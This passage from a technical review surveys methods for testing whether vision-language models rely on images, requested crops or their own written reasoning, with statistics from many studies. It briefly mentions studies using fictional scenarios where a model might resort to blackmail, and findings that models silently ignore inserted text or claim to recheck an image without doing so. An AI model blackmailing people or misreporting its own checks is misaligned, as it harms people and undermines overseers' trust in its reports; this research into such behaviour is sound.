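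To separate missing answers from wrong ones, Wang and colleagues repeated the test and required a final answer at the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B then scored 73.0 percent instead of 30.4, so most of its original 60.7-point drop came from runs that never answered. They attribute at least part of the remaining 18.1 points to lost visual evidence, but allow that other reactions may contribute. They also found that the same model scored 84.2 percent without any tool and with different instructions, about 11 points higher than with a history of wrong crops. Missing evidence alone would not explain that gap, which suggests that the other reactions matter a great deal.

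A third design keeps everything before the replacement and reads the answer immediately after it. Visual Evidence Gain works this way, using the average of three random crops for comparison. No later text can leak information, and the model can't request another crop, but the design misses any influence a crop would have had through later thoughts.

Text allows the same choice. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* reads the answer early. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, by contrast, Jia and Mu (2026) change one step, cut off everything after it and make the model continue from there.

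### Controls

A *neutral replacement* changes the channel without changing the evidence for any answer. For a crop, the experimenter could cover a patch of background the same size as the object. If this lowers accuracy as much as covering the object does, the disturbance caused the drop, rather than the loss of evidence.

A *true replacement* supplies correct content. The simplest version removes the original content and puts it back using the same procedure, which should leave the answer unchanged. Another version gives the model better content than it produced. Viveiros and colleagues did this with latent tokens computed from the correct intermediate image. These tokens made little difference to existing models. But after they trained a model on images with the relevant region masked, it scored 75 percent with the correct tokens and about 60 percent with uninformative ones, which shows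 that the method can detect reliance on the tokens.

The *capable set* contains only the questions that the model answers correctly without the intervention. Restricting the test to this set prevents the experimenter from mistaking the model's inability to answer a question for an effect of the intervention, but it hides any wrong answers that the intervention corrects. The set also includes lucky guesses if the model's output varies between runs. A model that gets a question right 60 percent of the time will get it wrong in 40 percent of reruns, even without the intervention. The experimenter therefore needs to rerun the model without the intervention for comparison.

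*Using several types of replacement* guards against the quirks of any one. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) corrupts the image given to Qwen3-VL-4B, then restores the model's internal states for the text. On questions about relations and locations, the correct answer returned at nearly the same rate whether the corrupted image was noise, black or white. On recognition questions, it returned 81.9 percent of the time with noise and 91.7 percent with either black or white.

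### A worked example with 191 questions

When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepEyes's crops with crops from the wrong places, accuracy on V* fell by 1.05 points (p = 0.6875, McNemar's test). The test uses only the questions whose answers changed between right and wrong. If the replacement has no systematic effect, each of these changes is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

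V* has 191 questions, so −1.05 points is a net loss of two answers. The paper's results table doesn't give the numbers lost and gained, but the p-value allows an inference:

| Answers lost | Answers gained | p |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5000 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6250 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6875 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.7266 |

The only combination that matches is four losses and two gains. Six coin tosses have 64 possible sequences, of which 22 contain two heads or fewer. Doubling 22/64 to count both directions gives 0.6875. DeepEyes originally answered 170 questions correctly, so the four losses are 2.4 percent of its capable set.

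The paper's appendix on flip rates offers a partial check on the inferred counts. It defines the effect as the rate of gains minus the rate of losses, and the total flip rate as their sum. The inferred counts give a total flip rate of 6/191, or 3.1 percent. Liu and colleagues also trained a model to make better use of its crops, and its effect was −3.66 points (p = 0.0156). Only seven losses and no gains fit those figures, which gives a total flip rate of 3.7 percent. This agrees with the appendix's statement that the trained model had more flips, and more losses, than the models it was compared with. The appendix plots the rates without listing them, so the exact counts are still inferred.

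If all k flips go the same way, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. Five flips give 0.0625 and six give 0.03125, so at least six flips are needed for p below 0.05. Six of 191 answers is 3.1 percentage points. If one answer flips from wrong to right, at least eight must flip from right to wrong to get p below 0.05.

A null result on V* therefore can't exclude a small effect. Suppose wrong crops change a model's answer from right to wrong on 3.1 percent of questions like these and never correct one. A random set of 191 questions would still contain fewer than six such changes about 44 percent of the time. For DeepEyes, a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 1.5. This is strong evidence against a large effect, but real crops may still have decided a few answers.

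Significant results on so few questions are fragile too. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on their trained model with noise, and with a mask over the relevant object wherever the crop contained it:

| Replacement | Change in points | p | Inferred losses and gains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crop from the wrong place | −3.66 | 0.0156 | 7 and 0 |
| Noise | −3.14 | 0.0703 | 7 and 1 |
| Mask | −2.62 | 0.1250 | 6 and 1 |

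All three effects are in the same direction, which is reassuring, but only the first is significant. It differs from the result with noise by a single gained answer.

Larger benchmarks help. On HR-Bench 4K, which has 800 questions, six one-way flips would change the score by only 0.75 points. DeepEyes's score fell by 0.75 points there, but p was 0.2379, which fits 12 losses and 6 gains. The 800 questions include the same base questions with their answer options in different orders, so they provide less independent evidence than 800 distinct questions would.

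Liu and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero. An experimenter who doesn't do this also needs repeated runs. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.4, 36.1 and 28.8 percent on V* across three runs with random crops, so the small gap between its first random-crop score and its noise score means little.

### Whether intervening changes the mechanism

These controls rely on the model processing a replacement much as it would the original. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that it may not. The researchers studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on 256 additions of two three-digit numbers, which the model worked through in writing using partial sums. They changed a digit in one partial sum and checked whether the next result changed to match.

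For the second summation step, the model followed the altered number only 21.1 percent of the time, which made the written number seem unimportant. Kang and colleagues then fixed the model's attention pattern, which determines how much each position draws on every other position. With patterns recorded from normal runs on other problems, the model followed the altered number 73.3 percent of the time. With patterns from runs that also contained an edit, it did so 14.7 percent of the time, so fixing the pattern did not by itself cause the increase. The model apparently detects the edit and draws less on the edited text.

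This is a case of pre-emption with a backup. In an undisturbed run, the model may well use the partial sum to get the next result, but when the sum looks wrong, the model can recalculate from the question. The edit shows that the model did not need the written number, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had not used it. The opposite error is possible if an intervention activates one of the dormant pathways that Grant and colleagues describe.

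The problem also occurs outside arithmetic. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) found that models sometimes recognise text that someone else inserted into their output, and often revert to their usual answer without mentioning the insertion.

One option is to resample the step, since text that the model writes in context is less likely to look foreign to it. Macar and colleagues compared resampling with inserting sentences from elsewhere, using fictional scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects than inserted ones, which had effects close to zero whether they were handwritten, taken from other models or taken from the same model's other runs. Apparently, even a sentence in the model's own wording can have little effect if it doesn't fit what came before, so there is reason to be cautious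 about replacing a whole chain of thought with a stock passage.

The larger effects don't prove that resampling measures the size of the effect correctly, though. A sentence of doubt written by the model may also introduce a new plan, and the measurement would then combine the effects of both. Resampling also works only if the model sometimes writes something different. If it always adds 111 and 400 correctly, resampling will never produce a wrong sum. An experimenter also can't resample a crop while keeping the request, because the same coordinates always return the same pixels.

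Kang and colleagues' remedy is to fix the attention pattern, but this imposes a pattern from other problems and prevents the model from checking its work, which the model may also do in undisturbed runs. They tested this remedy on one simple task, and most other steps showed a weaker shift.

The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that the answer did not require the original content. If accuracy holds up after an uninformative replacement, that claim is true even if the model changed its method. The original content may still have produced the answer in the undisturbed run. A better way to investigate that is to read the model's favoured answer just before and just after the real content arrives, because nothing in the trace up to that point is false or out of place.

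## Testing the input image against the text of the question

An experimenter can test whether the input image matters by removing it, swapping it for another, masking the region the question is about, or moving facts between the text and the image.

### Moving facts between words and picture

Removing an image often removes facts that appear nowhere else, so a fall in accuracy is unsurprising. *MathVerse* (2024), a benchmark of maths problems with diagrams, instead varies where the model has to find the facts. Each problem comes in six versions, which gives 15,672 test items. Four of the versions show the method:

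| Version | Words | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | The full problem, including facts that the diagram repeats | Present |
| Text-only | The same | Absent |
| Vision-dominant | The problem without its essential measurements | Present, with the measurements written on it |
| Vision-only | Almost nothing | Present, with the rest of the problem written on it |

If a model scores the same on the text-dominant and text-only versions, the diagram gave it no help beyond the text. The model may be unable to use diagrams, or it may not have needed this one. The vision-dominant version helps distinguish these cases, because solving it requires the measurements on the diagram. A low score on the vision-only version is harder to interpret, since the model might understand the geometry but misread the printed question.

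### Masking the relevant region

In Contrastive Region Masking, the experimenter covers part of an image and compares the model's reasoning with and without the mask, step by step. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to VisArgs, a dataset that marks which regions matter for each question. One image is an advertisement with a boy on a sofa in a forest, next to a panda using a laptop. Without the mask, a model concluded that the boy was looking at the panda. With the panda masked, it described a large black rectangle and concluded that the boy was watching television, apparently because it mistook the mask for a screen.

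As a control, Chaturvedi and colleagues also masked randomly chosen regions away from the relevant one. The table shows how often the final answer changed:

| Model | Relevant region masked | Random region masked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 75.7% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.7% | 75.5% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers changed almost as often when the mask covered something else as when it covered the relevant region. Its 10-point gap is the smallest of the four models, though without the control it would seem to depend most on the relevant region. Gemini 1.5 Flash has the largest gap, at 32 points. The scoring is part of the problem, because it counted an answer as changed if its similarity to the original fell below a threshold, so a reworded answer could count too.

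The results for individual steps are weaker still. The method counts a whole trace as disrupted if any step changes, and the disruption rate for Gemini 1.5 Flash was 79 percent with either mask. The mask is also present from the first word of the trace, so a later step may change only because an earlier one did. The experimenter would have to hide a region partway through the trace to find out which step uses it.

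*Believing Is Seeing* avoids the scoring problem by fixing two candidate answers in advance. Its test images contradict expectations. One, for example, shows a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of a parrot. The paper measures the margin, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the answer the image supports minus its score for the expected answer. Blurring only the unexpected object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, dividing the odds of an answer like "eagle" over one like "parrot" by about 1.8 to 6.8. Greying out an equally large region elsewhere changed the margin by at most 0.13 logits. Restoring just the object in a heavily blurred image raised the share of answers that matched the image by 10 to 35 percentage points.

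The same paper includes a simpler test of three recent commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When the researchers cropped the image to the unexpected object, the models kept the image's answer 83 to 91 percent of the time. With a random crop of the same size, they kept it 30 to 51 percent of the time, which shows that these answers depended on the object.

Experimenters should also check the image the model receives. Many models shrink a large image before encoding it, which can undo a blur. On three models with a fixed input size, blurring or adding noise to the full-size image had almost no effect, but doing the same after shrinking had a clear effect. An experimenter who checked only the full-size image might have concluded that image quality didn't matter.

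### Why attention weights are weak evidence

Attention weights seem like an easier alternative to these experiments, because the model already computes them. A model has many attention heads, which work in parallel to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies each token's value vector, which holds the content to pass on, by that token's weight and adds up the results.

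An attention weight therefore shows how much of a value vector is passed on. Even with a large weight, the effect on the answer can be small, because the vector may contain little useful information and later layers can leave it unused or cancel it. A small weight doesn't rule out influence either, since the question's tokens may already contain information from the image.

Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) report in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* that, in one run, LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave about 30 percent of its attention to a formatting marker at the start of the input. When they blocked all attention to that marker, the model's accuracy at naming fruit rose from 64.9 to 71.1 percent.

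A model can also attend to the right part of an image and still describe it incorrectly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find the differences between two nearly identical pictures. In some cases, the attention map highlighted the region that had changed, but the model's text got the change wrong.

### Blocking attention

Attention blocking means setting chosen weights in the attention map to zero and seeing whether the answer changes. Gupta and colleagues gave models a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle, and asked for both answers in a fixed sentence pattern. The pattern let them block attention to the image either while the model wrote "the fruit in the image is" or while it wrote the fruit's name.

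They also compared two kinds of block. A direct block stops only the current token from attending to the image, so information can still arrive through tokens in between. A total block stops every token after the image from passing it on. Accuracy at naming the fruit was as follows:

| Model | No block | Direct block at the name | Total block at the name | Total block during the introduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
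| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1% | 6.4% | 31.1% | 69.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9% | 33.4% | 15.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8% | 36.1% | 37.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3% | 46.7% | 28.5% | 69.5% |

The image mattered when the model named the fruit but hardly mattered a few words earlier. For the two 7B models, the total block did much more damage than the direct block, which suggests that much of the information passed through other tokens.

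The smallest model did worse with the direct block than with the total block, although the direct block removes less. Gupta and colleagues found that with the direct block, the model more often denied there was a fruit or borrowed a noun from the puzzle, as in "the fruit in the image is money". With the total block, it made more ordinary guesses, some of them correct. Accuracy under a block therefore also depends on how a model guesses, so the remaining 31.1 percent doesn't measure how much of the image got through.

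The instructions also matter at particular moments. LLaVA-OneVision-7B normally went on to answer the maths puzzle in 83.9 percent of runs, but this fell to 0.2 percent when the researchers blocked the instructions at the point where it should have moved from the fruit to the puzzle.

Raising attention to the image does not reliably make a model use it. When asked for the spatial relation shown in a picture and a conflicting one stated in a caption, LLaVA-OneVision-7B got both right 21.3 percent of the time. Boosting attention to the image throughout the answer reduced this to 8.6 percent. Boosting attention to the image only at the word for the picture's relation, and to the caption only at the word for the caption's relation, raised it to 49.8 percent.

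### When the model stops needing the image

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used blocking to find out how long a model needs the image. They mainly tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on artificial scenes of coloured shapes. In a typical conversation, the model is first asked which quarter of the picture contains the only yellow star, then how many green objects that quarter contains. Its first answer, "lower left", is correct but contains no information about colours.

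Blocking the image during the answer did not lower accuracy when the model answered a counting question immediately, as long as the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image. The block did lower accuracy when the model reasoned in words first. This loss was about a third smaller when the block began at the 32nd token instead of the first, and it was small when the block began at the 64th.

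The loss seems to depend mainly on whether the text already states the needed facts. A written list of every object and its colour removed the loss, but a list without the colours did not, and neither did unrelated text of the same length.

Osaka and colleagues also changed the image's content partway through the answer. They replaced the model's stored image vectors with vectors from a scene in which some objects had a different colour, so that the correct count changed. The model's answers shifted towards the new count when the replacement came before the model had written down the relevant colours, but the researchers observed no shift when it came afterwards.

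The same written reasoning can leave a model more or less dependent on the image, depending on what information it took in earlier. In another test, the researchers gave the model the same 64 tokens of reasoning in two conditions and then blocked the image. Accuracy fell from 87 to 81 percent when the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image, and from 80 to 66 percent when they had not.

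If blocking the image late has no effect, that is therefore poor evidence that the model did not use the image, because it may have read the image early, as in the case of the copied number plate.

### Scores for each channel's share

Several measures try to condense all this into the share that the text and the image each contribute.

*MM-SHAP* (2022), an early and influential example, uses Shapley values. It calculates one for every piece of the text and the image, ignores the signs, and adds them up:

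Text share = sum of |text values| / sum of |all values|

The text share is the sum of the absolute values of the words' contributions, divided by the same sum for words and image patches together. The image share is the remainder. These shares can mislead because they ignore whether a contribution raises or lowers the score. Suppose one word raises an answer's score by 3, another lowers it by 3, and an image patch raises it by 2. The text share is 6/8, or 75 percent, even though the words' net effect on the score is zero.

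The score also does not depend on whether the answer is right. One version of ALBEF, an early vision-language model, classified every caption as wrong, yet its text share still averaged 62.4 percent across a set of tests. The score is therefore useful for studying a failing model, but a balanced score is not evidence that a model processes images well.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, propose two indices based on attention. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) divides the average attention per text token by the average attention per image token:

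MDI = (attention to text / number of text tokens) / (attention to image / number of image tokens)

The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) divides the text's share of all attention by its share of all tokens:

AEI = text's share of attention / text's share of tokens

For both measures, a value above 1 means that the text gets more than its proportionate share. In the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the MDI was 33.1 on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. The image still received 54.4 percent of all input attention, but this was spread over far more tokens, so the text received more attention per token.

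Wu and colleagues' experiments show how much the index depends on token counts. In a model that reads graphs (networks of linked items), they repeated the graph's tokens ten times, which added no information. The late-layer MDI rose from 0.20 to 1.35, so a model that had favoured the graph now seemed to favour text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they kept only the most informative 10 percent of the image tokens. The MDI fell from 15.63 to 3.46, while accuracy barely changed, from 33.23 to 33.70 percent.

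Wu and colleagues also sorted MMMU-Pro questions by MDI and removed the images. Accuracy rose from 15 to 20 percent in the fifth of questions with the lowest MDI, where the image received relatively more attention per token. It fell from 30 to 10 percent in the fifth with the highest MDI. Of these two groups, removing the image therefore lowered accuracy only in the one where the index made the image look less important. The reported accuracies are all multiples of five, so each group may contain as few as 20 questions, and the pattern needs to be tested on more. They state that neither index is a causal measure.

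The score proposed by Amit and colleagues counts only the information unique to each input, so it omits synergistic information, which is available only when the inputs are combined. Much of the information useful for answering a question such as "what colour is the car on the left?" is synergistic, because neither the question nor the photograph gives the answer alone. On five benchmarks, the text's share for four models ranged from 49 to 65 percent, but this fairly even split excludes the synergistic information.

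### When the image contradicts what the model knows

It is easier to tell whether an answer came from the image or from the model's expectations when the two conflict. If the image shows a parrot and the model expects a parrot, the answer "parrot" could have come from either.

In *Believing Is Seeing*, a conflict counts only if the model gives the expected answer when it has no image. The eleven open models tested followed the image in 64 to 82 percent of the conflicts in the main set. They followed it more often when the image was clear and when the expectation was weak. But these two factors explain only 3 to 10 percent of the variation between cases, so they can't predict a particular answer.

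*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger influence from the image, which affected answers even when the question asked for general knowledge. The study showed five open models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry was in the picture or what colour strawberries usually are. The models answered the first question well. On the second, accuracy was 92 to 96 percent with a normal picture but only 18 to 56 percent with the recoloured one.

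Lietzow and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible and disabled a group of them, no more than 4.8 percent of all heads. Between 68 and 96 percent of the answers based on general knowledge switched to the colour in the image, while only 0.8 to 7.5 percent of the answers based on the image switched the other way. They conclude that models follow the image by default and need these heads to override it.

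This asymmetry may come partly from how the researchers chose the heads. They compared runs with the same image and different questions, so some of the heads may carry out the instruction in the word "usually". When they chose heads by varying the image and keeping the question fixed, disabling those heads switched up to 40.6 percent of the picture-based answers. The researchers suggest varying the image and the question together to separate the two roles.

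*Believing Is Seeing* also shows that the result depends on which heads the experimenter chooses. The researchers disabled 20 heads that push towards the image's answer. In most model designs, 4 to 25 percent of the answers that had followed the image then switched to the expected answer. Some heads evidently push towards the image's answer and others towards stored knowledge, so disabling one group can't show which source the model would follow in general.

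Models seem to rely on stored knowledge over the picture more often when the picture closely resembles something familiar. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tests models on well-known optical illusions in original and altered forms. Some alterations reverse the correct answer and others preserve it, so a model that uses the picture should change its answer only when the correct answer is reversed. Many models gave the same answer even when the visual evidence had changed, which suggests they recognised the illusion and recalled the usual explanation.

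### When the image contradicts what the model has written

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, swapped the image after the model had reasoned about it and reached an answer. They built 800 pairs of similar images with different correct answers. After the swap, they added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the reasoning and let the model continue.

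Most of the 15 open models tested seldom detected the image swap. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly when given only the second image, but 34.1 percent after the swap. Models trained to reason at length did worse than their ordinary counterparts. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points, while the ordinary version lost 17.9.

The second images were not much harder, since accuracy on the two sets differed by at most 6.3 points when the models saw each image alone. The models could also still read the new image. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy recovered to 85.4 percent when the user asked it in a new turn to look again, with all the earlier reasoning still in place.

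The result fits Osaka and colleagues' finding that the image matters less once the needed facts are in words. It may not reflect a flaw in the model, since images don't normally change in the middle of an answer and the model can usually rely on what it has already written. The swap shows that a model can write "let me check the image again" without really checking it. It doesn't show that the image had no influence on the original reasoning, which the image may well have determined entirely.

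### Why the studies disagree

Some of these studies describe models as dominated by text, and others find that vision is the default. A single model can support either conclusion. The following results are all for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Measurement | Result | What it seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| MDI in the last layers, on MMMU-Pro (Wu and colleagues) | 15.6 | Text dominates |
| Text's share of unique information, on five benchmarks (Amit and colleagues) | 52–59% | The two are nearly balanced |
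| Conflicts between the image and stored knowledge (*Believing Is Seeing*) | The image wins 73% | The image dominates |
| Yes-or-no questions about photographs (*Believing Is Seeing*) | 69% correct when the image agrees with the model's answer without it, 47% when it disagrees | The answer given without the image has a strong pull |

The last two rows come from the same paper, so a change of task alone can reverse the impression the results give. On the yes-or-no questions, the model's answer without an image came mostly from a bias toward yes or no, not from a learned association such as the one between pirates and parrots.

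Much of the disagreement also comes from different meanings of "text". Wu and colleagues mean the words in the prompt. Lietzow and colleagues mean knowledge the model acquired in training, which may not appear in the prompt. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the text that prevails is the model's own reasoning. These findings are compatible, because a model could follow the image over its stored knowledge and still follow its own reasoning over a new image.

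The causal tests deserve more weight than the attention indices. They all show that the image usually has a real effect, but they don't support a general ranking of image over text. A useful report would specify the kind of text, whether it agreed with the image, and when during the answer the intervention took place.

### Visual errors in the strongest models

Most of this evidence comes from open models far weaker than the best current systems. The available evidence on the strongest models is mainly about mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the models answered each one several times.

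The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but their chance of getting all four variants right on four tries each averaged 85.8 percent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the 18 models, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

The 73 percent figure depends partly on the choice of questions. About 58 percent of them include an image, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses, so the problem appears in more than one benchmark.

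These results measure whether a model answers correctly, not whether it relies on the image. If a picture shows four mugs without steam, a model that answers "three" may have based its answer entirely on the picture and misread it. Another model might answer "four" because that is a common answer to such questions. To measure reliance, an experimenter would have to add steam to one of the four mugs and see whether the answer changed to "three".

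## Testing image crops the model requests while reasoning

Requested crops matter much more for some models and benchmarks than for others. Some models answer almost equally well whatever crop they receive, others are strongly affected by a wrong one, and the best results on some benchmarks depend on zooming in.

### Damaging the text or the crops

Liu and colleagues measured their Textual Effect and Visual Effect on DeepEyes and on Pixel-Reasoner, another model that learned to request crops through reinforcement learning. Both models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

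| Model | Benchmark | Mistake in the text | Crop from the wrong place |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepEyes | V* | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | −3.16 | −0.55 |

All six text effects are statistically significant by McNemar's test, and none of the crop effects are. The last column is good evidence that these two models seldom needed the crop once their thoughts were in place.

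The comparison between the two columns is less informative, because the text edits were much stronger than the crop edits. GPT-4o wrote the mistakes, following instructions to choose a wrong option from the question's list and change every mention in the thoughts to match it. The edited text therefore pointed to a particular wrong answer, whereas a crop of another part of the photograph usually points to no answer. When the crop was replaced, the thoughts also still described what the real crop had shown. A fairer test would compare the false text with a crop that also points to a wrong answer, such as one that clearly shows a leather glove.

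DeepEyes scored 89 percent on V* before the stronger edit introduced mistakes and about 76 percent afterward, so it could still find the answer in the photograph on most questions.

### Whether the crops contained the answer

A crop may have no effect because it shows the wrong thing, or because the model already has the information. To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the crops in two ways:

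- *Relevance.* GPT-4o received the question, the crops and the model's answer, and judged whether the crops supported every part of the answer.
- *Sufficiency.* Crops counted as sufficient if GPT-4o could answer the question correctly from them and their coordinates alone.

On V*, the percentages of relevant and sufficient crops were as follows:

| Type of question | DeepEyes, relevant | DeepEyes, sufficient | Pixel-Reasoner, relevant | Pixel-Reasoner, sufficient |
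|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attribute of one object | 75.7 | 85.4 | 35.1 | 45.0 |
| Relation between objects | 10.4 | 19.4 | 12.5 | 34.7 |
| All | 50.0 | 59.4 | 26.2 | 41.0 |

DeepEyes's crops covered 0.7 percent of the photograph on average. A crop that small can show an object's colour but rarely its position relative to other objects, which probably explains the low scores on relations.

These scores help explain why the crops had little effect. On attribute questions, most of DeepEyes's crops contained the answer, but replacing them lowered accuracy by only 0.87 points, so they were mostly redundant. On relation questions, most crops were insufficient, yet DeepEyes still answered 87 percent correctly, so those answers must have come largely from the original photograph.

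GPT-4o's grades are approximate. Liu and colleagues labelled all the V* traces by hand and found that GPT-4o agreed with the human labels about 90 percent of the time on relevance and 91 percent on sufficiency. But its errors affected the two models unequally. Human annotators judged that 53.6 percent of DeepEyes's traces and 37.2 percent of Pixel-Reasoner's had relevant crops, a gap of 16 points. With GPT-4o's grades, the gap was 24 points.

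The scores also depended on the settings. When the researchers raised GPT-4o's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0.2, DeepEyes's sufficiency score on relation questions rose from 19.4 to 29.9 percent. DeepEyes stayed ahead of Pixel-Reasoner on V* overall with every judge and setting they tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

Liu and colleagues also found that neither crop score was consistently related to answer accuracy across models and question types.

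### Turning the tool on and off

Wang and colleagues audited six open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters at three levels. They switched the zoom tool on or off, corrupted every crop while the model was reasoning, and swapped a single crop at a fixed point in the trace. Five of the models request crops with a fixed command. The sixth, Thyme, writes Python code to produce them. The table shows accuracy on V* for the first two levels, and how often runs with random crops reached the limit of 12 calls:

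| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Runs reaching the limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

The first two columns give the average treatment effect of the tool, which ranges from zero for DeepEyes to 6.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. The effect also varies between benchmarks. Mini-o3 gained 21.3 points on VisualProbe, which tests searching for small targets in large images. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 11.7 points on VisualProbe but lost 3.7 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a broader set of real-world images.

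These gains may not all come from the crops, because Wang and colleagues also replaced each model's official instructions with a short generic prompt in the runs without the tool. Thyme gained 3.0 points with the tool even though it averaged only 0.1 calls per question, and random crops removed just 1.0 of those points. Some of its gain probably came from the official instructions.

### Why some models collapse and others barely react

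With random crops, DeepEyes and Thyme scored about the same as before, while Mini-o3 fell by 64.2 points. All three started from the same language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the difference comes from what they learned to do with a crop.

Thyme seldom requested a crop, so on most questions there was nothing to corrupt. DeepEyes usually requested one, but on V* it never made another request after receiving an image, and it gave an answer regardless of what the image showed. Mini-o3 often detected that the crop did not match its request and tried again, which raised its average from 2.1 calls per question to 9.1. Most of its runs reached the limit, and those that ended without an answer were counted as wrong.

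In the control that forced a final answer at the limit, Mini-o3's score rose from 23.6 to 36.6 percent, so missing answers explain 13.0 points of its drop and 51.2 points remain. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B both recovered much more, and only 16.8 points of the 4B model's drop remained.

Wang and colleagues call Mini-o3 especially brittle. As with Qwen3-VL-8B, lost evidence can explain only part of the remaining drop. Mini-o3 scored 82.3 percent with no crops, only 5.5 points below its score with real ones, so most of the 51 points must come from the effect of a long history of wrong crops.

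The collapse shows that a crop's content can change what Mini-o3 does, which is hardly true of DeepEyes. But it greatly overstates how many of Mini-o3's correct answers depend on crops. Measuring that requires changing one crop and reading the answer before the model can react.

### Visual Evidence Gain

The third level of the audit does this. Wang and colleagues stop a run just before a call, add the marker that normally opens the answer, and read the probability of each option. They summarise the result as a gap:

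g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

The gap runs from −1, when the model is certain of a wrong option, to +1, when it is certain of the right one. They take the same reading after the request and the real crop, and again after the same request and a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the photograph. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the difference between the two changes:

VEG = (g with real crop − g before) − (g with random crop − g before)

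Suppose the gap is 0.2 before a call, 0.9 after the real crop and 0.3 after a random one. The real crop raises the gap by 0.7 and the random crop raises it by 0.1, so VEG, the difference between these increases, is 0.6. The request is the same in both cases, so its effect cancels out.

The averages on V* were:

| Model | Change with real crop | Change with random crop | VEG | Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero | Calls with VEG beyond 0.1 either way |
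|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% | 13% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% | 29% |

For DeepEyes, the real crop produced an improvement of 0.412 and a random crop produced 0.359, a difference of 0.053. The random crop produced 87 percent as much improvement as the real one, so comparing only the readings before and after the call would greatly overestimate what the crop's content contributed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the real crop produced an improvement of 0.200 and a random crop produced 0.001, a difference of 0.198 before rounding, so almost all of the improvement depended on what the crop showed.

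Wang and colleagues attribute the change seen with a random crop to the call itself. They also describe DeepEyes as "structurally inactive", which is slightly too strong. Most of its crops made little difference, but in about 20 of its 154 calls, the real crop moved the gap by more than 0.1 compared with a random one.

An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. Qwen3-VL-8B's VEG averaged +0.28 in runs with a correct final answer and −0.20 in runs with a wrong one. In the runs with wrong answers, the real crops tended to push the model away from the correct answer.

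Mini-o3's later calls were less useful than its first. Its average VEG fell from 0.104 on the first call to 0.070 on the second, 0.032 on the third and 0.011 from the fourth onwards. The share of calls that clearly hurt, with VEG below −0.05, rose from 11 to 21 percent.

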